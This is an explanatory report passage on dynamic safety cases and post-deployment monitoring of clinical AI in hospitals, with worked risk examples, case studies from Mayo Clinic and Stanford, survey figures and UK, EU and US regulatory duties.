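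A late alert is already in the hazard log, with slow entry of readings as its cause. The team adds an entry for the new cause:

| Field | New entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Alert comes late or not at all |
| Cause | Night-time blood samples from the respiratory ward wait for a porter |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, organ failure, death |
| Interim control | Nurses call a porter for each lactate sample and check the patient every hour until the result arrives |
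| Remaining risk | Raised from low to medium |
| Responsible person and review | Ward manager, in four weeks |

The revised argument treats the ward separately:

- Claim: the hospital controls the risk from late lactate results on the respiratory ward at night.
- Argument: urgent collection prevents most delays, and hourly checks protect patients whose results are still late.
- Evidence: arrival times for night-time samples, and a weekly audit of the checks.

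The safety case previously assumed, without checking, that urgent collection works. It now treats this as a claim with its own evidence. The team tests the claim with the same metric, counting only night-time samples, about 40 a month. If the true share arriving in time were exactly 90%, chance alone would bring the number below 36 of 40 in 37% of months, so the team sets the alarm at eight or more late results. This gives a false alarm in about 4% of months if the true share is 90%, and catches the problem in about 94% of months if the share is only 70%.

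The team also tracks how many lactate samples nurses take at night. If calling a porter is a nuisance, nurses may take fewer samples. The share that arrive in time could then improve while patients receive worse care.

### Four kinds of update

The lactate problem changed a risk estimate and added a cause to a known hazard. Other findings call for different updates, some of which software can automate more fully than others.

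| Update | Example | What software can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence for the same claim | Results arrive on time for another month | Add the figures and the date | Whether the data still measure what the claim is about |
| Changed risk estimate | Late alerts are more common than expected | Recalculate the rate and compare it with the limit | Whether the risk is acceptable |
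| New hazard | Nurses stop checking patients who have no alert | Search for unusual patterns | Whether the pattern is dangerous, and how to control it |
| Withdrawal of the tool | An update makes the tool miss most cases | Warn staff, or hide the tool's output under a rule agreed in advance | Whether patients are safer without the tool |

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a simple rule for changing a risk estimate. Suppose the original estimate is equivalent to *m* events in *N* uses. The expected number in the next *k* uses is then *k* × *m*/*N*. If people observe *x* events and *x* is higher than this, rounded to the nearest whole number, the new estimate is

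(m + x) / (N + k)

If the imaginary hospital expects two seriously late alerts per 1,000 patients, it expects one among the next 500. It finds four. Adding these to the original two per 1,000 gives a new estimate of six per 1,500, or four per 1,000.

The calculation is easy to automate, but a hospital should not rely on it alone. Even if the true rate has not changed, two or more late alerts would occur by chance in 26% of such periods, and the estimate would rise each time. The estimate also responds slowly to a real change because it combines old and new data. In the example, the rate in the latest period is eight per 1,000, twice the new estimate.

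Denney and colleagues also propose colouring each claim green, orange or red according to how much confidence the data support. Under a strict rule, a claim turns red if any claim below it is red. Under a permissive rule, one green claim below it is enough to keep it from turning red. A hospital should use the strict rule for hazards, because good evidence about false alerts does not make up for a failure to control missing alerts.

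If the estimated risk exceeds the agreed target, Denney and colleagues would stop operation. An aircraft can stay on the ground, but a hospital still has to find its sepsis cases, so before turning the tool off it must check that nurses can find them without it.

*ACCESS* (2024) describes a method for engineering systems around their safety cases, in which an automated evaluation reports whether the safety argument still holds but does not control the system. This is a sensible default for hospitals. Automatic shutdown should be limited to dangers that staff have defined beforehand, such as a recommended dose far above the safe maximum.

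### York's BIG Argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, presents a template for organising a safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The template links an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk to an argument about the system in its setting, and then to technical arguments about the model. It has separate patterns for single-purpose models, such as a sepsis score, and general-purpose models, such as language models that draft clinical notes.

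Late lactate results add little to the average risk across the hospital, but almost all of the added risk falls on one ward's patients at night. The ethical part of the BIG Argument would change how the hospital assesses these delays, because the hospital would also have to show that it distributes benefits and remaining risks fairly.

A team can also trace a hazard to the model's training, as Jia and colleagues did with their sepsis treatment system. The original model recommended a large, sudden change in vasopressor dose in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised such jumps during training, which reduced the figure to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so a team would have to justify the remaining jumps in the safety case or add another control.

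The BIG Argument provides the structure of a safety case but no procedure for updating it. It recommends a dynamic safety case for that purpose and calls for case studies of real AI systems.

### Use in hospitals and elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published an account of a hospital using a dynamic safety case in 2025 or 2026. The closest examples have only some of the components of one. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published work, a service called ACR Assess-AI monitors imaging tools at several healthcare facilities. When a tool's performance falls, clinical administrators can review the cases, and their findings improve the monitoring. The paper does not describe a link from these findings to a safety argument.

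*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which staff review the tool every quarter and validate it again if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. These fixed limits could serve as indicators in a safety case, but a hospital would still have to connect them to particular claims. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes a safety case with criteria for reassessing whether an AI agent should continue to act for a particular patient, but does not report a deployment.

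Practice is at an early stage in industry too. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which covers robots that work alongside people, reports that "practical applications remain scarce". The paper examines how cobot standards shape the structure and content of a safety case, and identifies indicators that can be extracted from the case. It also offers basic argument patterns and proposes adding a digital twin, a software model of the robot, to reduce uncertainty.

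Collaborative robots should be easier to monitor than hospital tools. Sensors can measure a robot's force and speed directly, and standards help define what is safe. A sepsis score has no such agreed measure, since even the number of sepsis cases depends on how sepsis is defined. Hospitals should therefore start with a few indicators for controls they can measure well, such as the arrival of blood results.

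### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known safety case that was mere paperwork was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss.

Hawkins takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. But this evidence is one investigator's judgement about one accident. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge in *Safety Cases* that very little research has examined whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. They add that most safety methods have the same problem, because their effects are hard to measure.

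Updating the safety case frequently does not ensure that a hospital uses it, because a dashboard can be neglected as easily as a report. The hospital can check by counting how many of the past year's revisions changed something on a ward. If none did, it should probably shift some of the time it spends on the document to the wards.

Confirmation bias is a more specific danger. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest. Hawkins addresses this with a method that requires safety-case authors to challenge each level of their own argument before they continue. They can rebut a challenge, change the design or argument, add evidence for a doubtful point, or arrange checks and monitoring during use. Independent reviewers then look for challenges the authors missed.

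Hawkins uses an imaginary insulin pump as an example. Its hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Past experience with such pumps shows that their materials can cause allergic reactions, so the authors add a fourth hazard to the log and a new claim to the safety case. They also add a process for users to report new hazards, since the log may still be incomplete.

The method should reduce confirmation bias but cannot remove it. Indicators monitor only the claims and challenges that somebody thought of, so every indicator can be green while an unlisted hazard harms patients. Hospitals still need incident reports, ward visits and searches of data that the current argument does not use.

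### Whether a revision discredits the first argument

If experience with a tool in use forces a change to its safety argument, critics can say that the argument was invalid from the start. Denney and colleagues mention this view in describing traditional safety cases, which people write before release and do not expect to change often. The criticism is partly fair, because a regulator or hospital board relied on that argument when approving the tool.

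Kelly and McDermid argue that the first safety case has to rely on predictions about how the system and its users will behave, so some revision is almost inevitable. *Validation is not enough* similarly treats validation of a clinical tool as evidence that holds only under certain conditions and for a limited time.

Whether the criticism is fair depends on why the argument changed. In the lactate example, the one-hour assumption was true until the respiratory ward moved in September, so the original argument was sound. If results from that ward had always been late, the argument would have been wrong when the hospital approved it. In that case, the hospital should admit the mistake and check the argument's other untested assumptions.

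*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which concerns automated vehicles, sets a stricter standard, under which a safety argument should never be invalid after release and indicators should prompt an update before the risk becomes unreasonable. The imaginary hospital failed to meet this standard for several weeks. It could have done so by linking the assumption to its plans for moving wards, or by setting an early warning for typical delays above 45 minutes.

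### Noisy data and controls that seem unnecessary

Automatic updates could also remove a control that patients need. Suppose all 40 night-time results in a month arrived on time because nurses on the respiratory ward called a porter for each sample. Software that used only the arrival times might remove the requirement to call. By the rule of three, 40 results without a delay are also compatible with a true late rate as high as 7.5%, even with the calls in place.

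People can make the same mistake without automation, as the York researchers may have done when they dropped epidurals from their beta-blocker argument. As with causes, removing a control should require stronger evidence than adding one. Fairly weak evidence is enough for software to mark a claim as doubtful or request an extra check. Before removing a control, a person should have to show that the cause of the hazard has gone, because a lack of recent harm may only mean that the control is working.

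For the respiratory ward, that would mean introducing hourly collections at night and confirming that they take place. The hospital could then stop the special calls for porters but keep the hourly patient checks for another month, in case the new collections are less reliable at weekends.

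## Who monitors, and what the rules require

In the examples so far, the imaginary hospital's safety team could rerun the sepsis score, read the notes and rewrite the safety case. Most real hospitals buy at least some of their tools, so three parties each hold part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The model, its training data, software changes, complaints from all customers | What staff did after an alert, and what happened to the patient |
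| Hospital | Inputs, alerts, treatment, outcomes, and local changes such as a new analyser | The inside of the model, and whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Regulator | Incident reports about the same tool from many sites | Failures that nobody reported, and how often hospitals used the tool |

Suppose an update makes the sepsis score misread one type of blood result. The manufacturer knows about the update, each hospital sees its own missed patients, and the regulator may notice similar reports from three cities. Unless they share this information, none of them can explain the problem.

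*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work so that developers track drift and technical stability while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their workflow. This division is sensible, but it leaves a gap because developers need patient outcomes, which hospitals hold, to tell whether drift has made a tool less accurate. Patients can't fill this gap. They and their families often notice harm first, but Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that they rarely see the AI tools involved in their care.

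Often nobody in a hospital is responsible for monitoring. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. The interviewees knew that models deteriorate, but their institutions rewarded new projects more than maintenance. Another explanation Owens and colleagues give is that a hospital may escape liability for harm it never looked for. The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are.

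According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations give each tool three owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. Together they have the necessary skills, but one of them still needs the authority to stop the tool.

### A palliative-care model at the Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring one model, Control Tower, which predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. The Mayo Clinic introduced the model in 2018. It uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

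Four members of the development team took monthly turns checking a monitoring dashboard every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to roughly 9 to 17 hours a year. Building the dashboard had taken six months, and repairs took extra time.

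The dashboard compared the latest two weeks of inputs and predictions with the training data. It also ranked the inputs by importance to the model so that staff could deal with the most influential first. At one point it showed a gradual fall in troponin tests. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed the problem by linking that code to the existing input. Faust and colleagues warn that a model that retrained itself might have learned from the missing results instead.

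Team members could disagree about whether a 5% shift in an input mattered, so whoever noticed a shift emailed the others and they decided together. They then told clinicians how far to trust the tool:

| Colour | Meaning | What clinicians should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Normal operation | Nothing |
| Green | Minor change in layout | Nothing |
| Yellow | Possible loss of performance, such as day-old scores | Use the tool at their discretion |
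| Red | Serious error, such as an input missing entirely | Stop using the tool until the team has fixed it |

The monitor's main weakness was its lack of outcome data. The team had planned a data feed showing which patients received palliative care, but other projects took priority. The predicted risks stayed fairly stable for two years, but that does not show that they stayed accurate. Monitoring also depended on other departments. When the clinic furloughed IT staff during the pandemic, repairs that normally took a day could take a week.

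### Stanford Health Care's framework

Stanford's framework covers many tools and starts from the action that should follow a finding. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues published it in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. The measures fall into three groups: system integrity, performance and impact.

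*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for ChatEHR, which connects language models to patients' records. ChatEHR runs seven fixed tasks, such as looking for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and has a chat window where clinicians can ask their own questions. The table combines the paper's account with *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the framework by the company OwnYourAI. The information about reviewers comes second-hand from that summary.

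| Group | Question | Examples from ChatEHR | Reviewers | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Does the tool run? | Errors, response times, records processed | Engineers | Repair a data connection |
| Performance | Are its outputs right? | Results on test cases, clinicians' agreement | Data scientists and informaticists | Change the language model |
| Impact | Does it help? | Share of flagged patients who get follow-up | Analysts and the managers responsible for the service | Change the workflow or retire the tool |

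To check system integrity, staff periodically re-extract some test patients' records and compare them with the originals. A difference can reveal lost data or a change in how clinicians document care.

To monitor performance, the team reruns each fixed task on its test cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a language model. Clinicians also judge live outputs, and the team adds their judgements to the test set. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions and 78% of the suggestions for surgical co-management, in which another service helps look after surgical patients. These figures do not cover suitable patients whom the tool never flagged. Some tasks had no performance figure because Stanford introduced them before it consistently collected feedback.

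Impact can differ considerably from performance. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care and 50% were seen by the co-management service. OwnYourAI describes how Stanford responded when follow-up fell short of its thresholds for a model used to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients had the recommended examination.

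The chat window is harder to monitor because nobody can prepare test cases for every question. The team therefore sorts the questions automatically by purpose and has found 849 clusters of medical tasks. This can reveal unplanned uses, although clinicians agreed with the sorting in only about 74% of a sample.

User feedback alone would give too favourable a picture. Only about 5% of users provide any, and 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. An automated check of 719 summaries found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record contradicted or did not support. The ratings and the check cover different samples, but busy clinicians probably do not verify every sentence before rating a summary.

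Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost may be too much for health systems with limited resources, and that departments can disagree about what counts as success. Stanford pays about $1,500 a month in language-model fees for the chat window, not including the cost of the people who do the monitoring.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, state that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. The figure seems to come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, and it means something narrower. The federal health technology office, ONC, reports these answers from hospitals that used predictive AI:

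| Monitoring or evaluation after implementation | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| All or most models | 58% |
| Some or few models | 20% |
| Did not know | 18% |

By ONC's count, 79% of these hospitals did at least some monitoring (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Conteh and colleagues' figures for accuracy and bias checks, taken from the same study, also match ONC's "all or most" category, so a mix-up is likely. Since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, about 41% of all hospitals monitored all or most of their models.

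The "did not know" answers are more worrying than the low figure. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, yet nearly one in five of these respondents could not say whether anyone checked the models. Three quarters of hospitals named more than one accountable group, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%).

Even the 79% figure may be too high. About half of hospitals responded, and they reported on themselves. The question covered any "evaluation or monitoring", so a single check could count. It also left out generative AI, which 77% of US hospitals were using by 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

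Dolin and colleagues cite a review of manufacturers' documents which found that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may have plans they did not publish.

The same caution applies to *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post about a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after release. Yesil concludes that oversight was "entirely absent", though a study may have had oversight without mentioning it. The post also does not name the review, so the claim is hard to check.

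### Duties in the UK, the EU and the US

In England, the clinical risk standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician responsible for the process. After release, manufacturers and user organisations must each collect and review reported safety concerns and decide whether they undermine their own safety case. These reports can reveal unforeseen hazards, but neither standard requires a hospital to search its routine data for them.

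If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer has further duties. In Great Britain, surveillance regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025 require the manufacturer to have a plan for collecting data on the device in use. It must report serious incidents within 15 days at most, and must also report significant rises in the frequency or severity of incidents. The Royal College's guidance includes advice for radiology departments on local checks.

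EU device law requires manufacturers to actively collect and analyse data throughout a device's life. When the law also requires clinical follow-up, manufacturers must try to identify previously unknown side effects and emerging risks, which is the closest the law comes to requiring a search for unforeseen hazards.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. The manufacturer must systematically collect and analyse data on performance, including data that hospitals provide. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to use those data to evaluate risks it had not already identified. Hospitals must follow the instructions for monitoring, tell the manufacturer about risks they find, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a slow decline in performance.

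As of December 2026, these AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set a start date of 2 August 2027, and the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment would move it to August 2028. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that manufacturers will be able to add the new monitoring to their existing device procedures. The amendment lets the European Commission limit some requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

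In the United States, the FDA relies mainly on incident reports. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA can order surveillance studies of some higher-risk devices, but it does not require hospitals to check a tool's accuracy.

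| Rule | Who must act | Duty concerning known measures | Duty concerning unforeseen hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and hospital | Keep the hazard log and safety case up to date | Review whatever people report |
| British device regulations | Manufacturer | Report serious incidents and rising trends | Review data from use, where a new problem may appear |
| EU device law | Manufacturer | Track incidents and set indicators with thresholds | Look for unknown side effects and emerging risks |
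| EU AI Act (not yet in force for devices) | Manufacturer, with data from hospitals | Check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements | Evaluate new risks found in monitoring data |
| FDA incident reporting | Manufacturer and hospital | Report deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions | None beyond investigating events that come to light |

None of these rules specifies how to look for an unforeseen hazard in hospital records. A manufacturer could analyse every complaint and still miss the imaginary hospital's paracetamol problem, because nobody had complained about it.

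Device rules also leave out many tools. Khan and Saeed note that the same language model may face only transparency duties when it does administrative work but count as a medical device when it advises on a particular patient. Errors in an AI scribe's drafts can also affect treatment, so a hospital should not judge a tool's risk by its legal category.

### The case for monitoring locally

The causes in the earlier examples were a bedside analyser, a missing tube system and a new way of giving paracetamol. A national monitor would not have known about any of them. Local staff can visit the ward, read the notes and change the routine the same day.

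National averages can also hide a local failure, as the imaginary hospital's average hid the late blood results on one ward. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how models perform at a large academic centre but have no idea how they work in a small community hospital in Idaho.

Small hospitals have the fewest means to check their systems. ONC found that larger, urban hospitals and those in a hospital group were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, lack of technical skill and a belief that the checks aren't required among the possible reasons.

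A small hospital also has too few patients to detect a decline in a tool's performance quickly, so money would solve only part of the problem. Suppose it treats 1,000 inpatients a year, 40 of whom have sepsis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the tool's sensitivity from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 400 sepsis cases from before the fall and as many from after, which would take almost 20 years to collect.

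### The case for sharing the work

Ten such hospitals could collect the same data in about two years, and a hundred in a few months. The argument is stronger for rare harms. If a tool harms one patient in 10,000 and a hospital uses it on 2,000 patients a year, staff will see about one case every five years and probably take it for bad luck. Across 100 such hospitals there would be about 20 cases a year.

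Comparing hospitals also helps investigators find a cause. They should start with the site if alerts fall at only one, but with the update if alerts fall at 30 sites in the week it was released.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviews 19 proposed governance frameworks. Sixteen emphasise monitoring, but only two call for a national system to monitor safety after release. Conteh and colleagues point out that no single body in the United States coordinates the agencies with a role in hospital AI.

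Hospitals can share the work of monitoring without pooling patients' records, as the FAMOS study at two NHS sites showed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals jointly monitor the models' abilities, such as summarising, across many uses without exchanging data or models. Hospitals would have to record their use of the models in the same way, but *A global log for medical AI* (2025) finds no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in care. It proposes one, MedLog, and evaluates it in four clinical deployments.

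Pooled incident reports are easier to start with. ECRI runs a patient safety organisation, a type of body that US law has recognised since 2005 so that hospitals can share reports confidentially. A contract between the FDA and ECRI, announced in November 2026, could help connect these reports with the FDA's own. Staff would still report only some of the failures.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues for a cheaper approach that concentrates on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. One of its two proposals is to retest these devices periodically on existing test data. Retesting would detect an update that made a tool worse, but it would miss the effect of the circulating virus that halved the sepsis score's positive predictive value, because the patients in the old data would not have had the virus.

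A small hospital would probably do best to run the simple checks itself and share the statistical ones. Its staff can count missing scores, read incident reports and keep a record of local changes. A hospital group, a regional service or the manufacturer can combine outcomes from many sites to measure accuracy. If the manufacturer does this, someone independent should be able to check the results, since the manufacturer has an interest in reporting high accuracy.

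### Access to suppliers' models

A hospital can monitor a great deal without seeing inside a supplier's model if it has the inputs, the outputs, the software version and the patient's outcome. But it cannot tell from these data why an update changed the scores, or whether the training data included patients like its own.

A company that sells a scribe built on a language model may rent the model from a second company, which can retrain it without the hospital doing anything. Khan and Saeed note that even the seller may be unable to make the second company hand over documentation unless the contract requires it.

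A hospital's contract for a machine-learning tool should require advance notice of updates, access to the tool's logs, and a period in which the old and new versions can run on the same patients. It should also let the hospital share its findings with other customers and the regulator. A small hospital has little bargaining power alone, but hospitals that buy as a group can ask for the same terms. They should do so before their staff come to depend on the tool.
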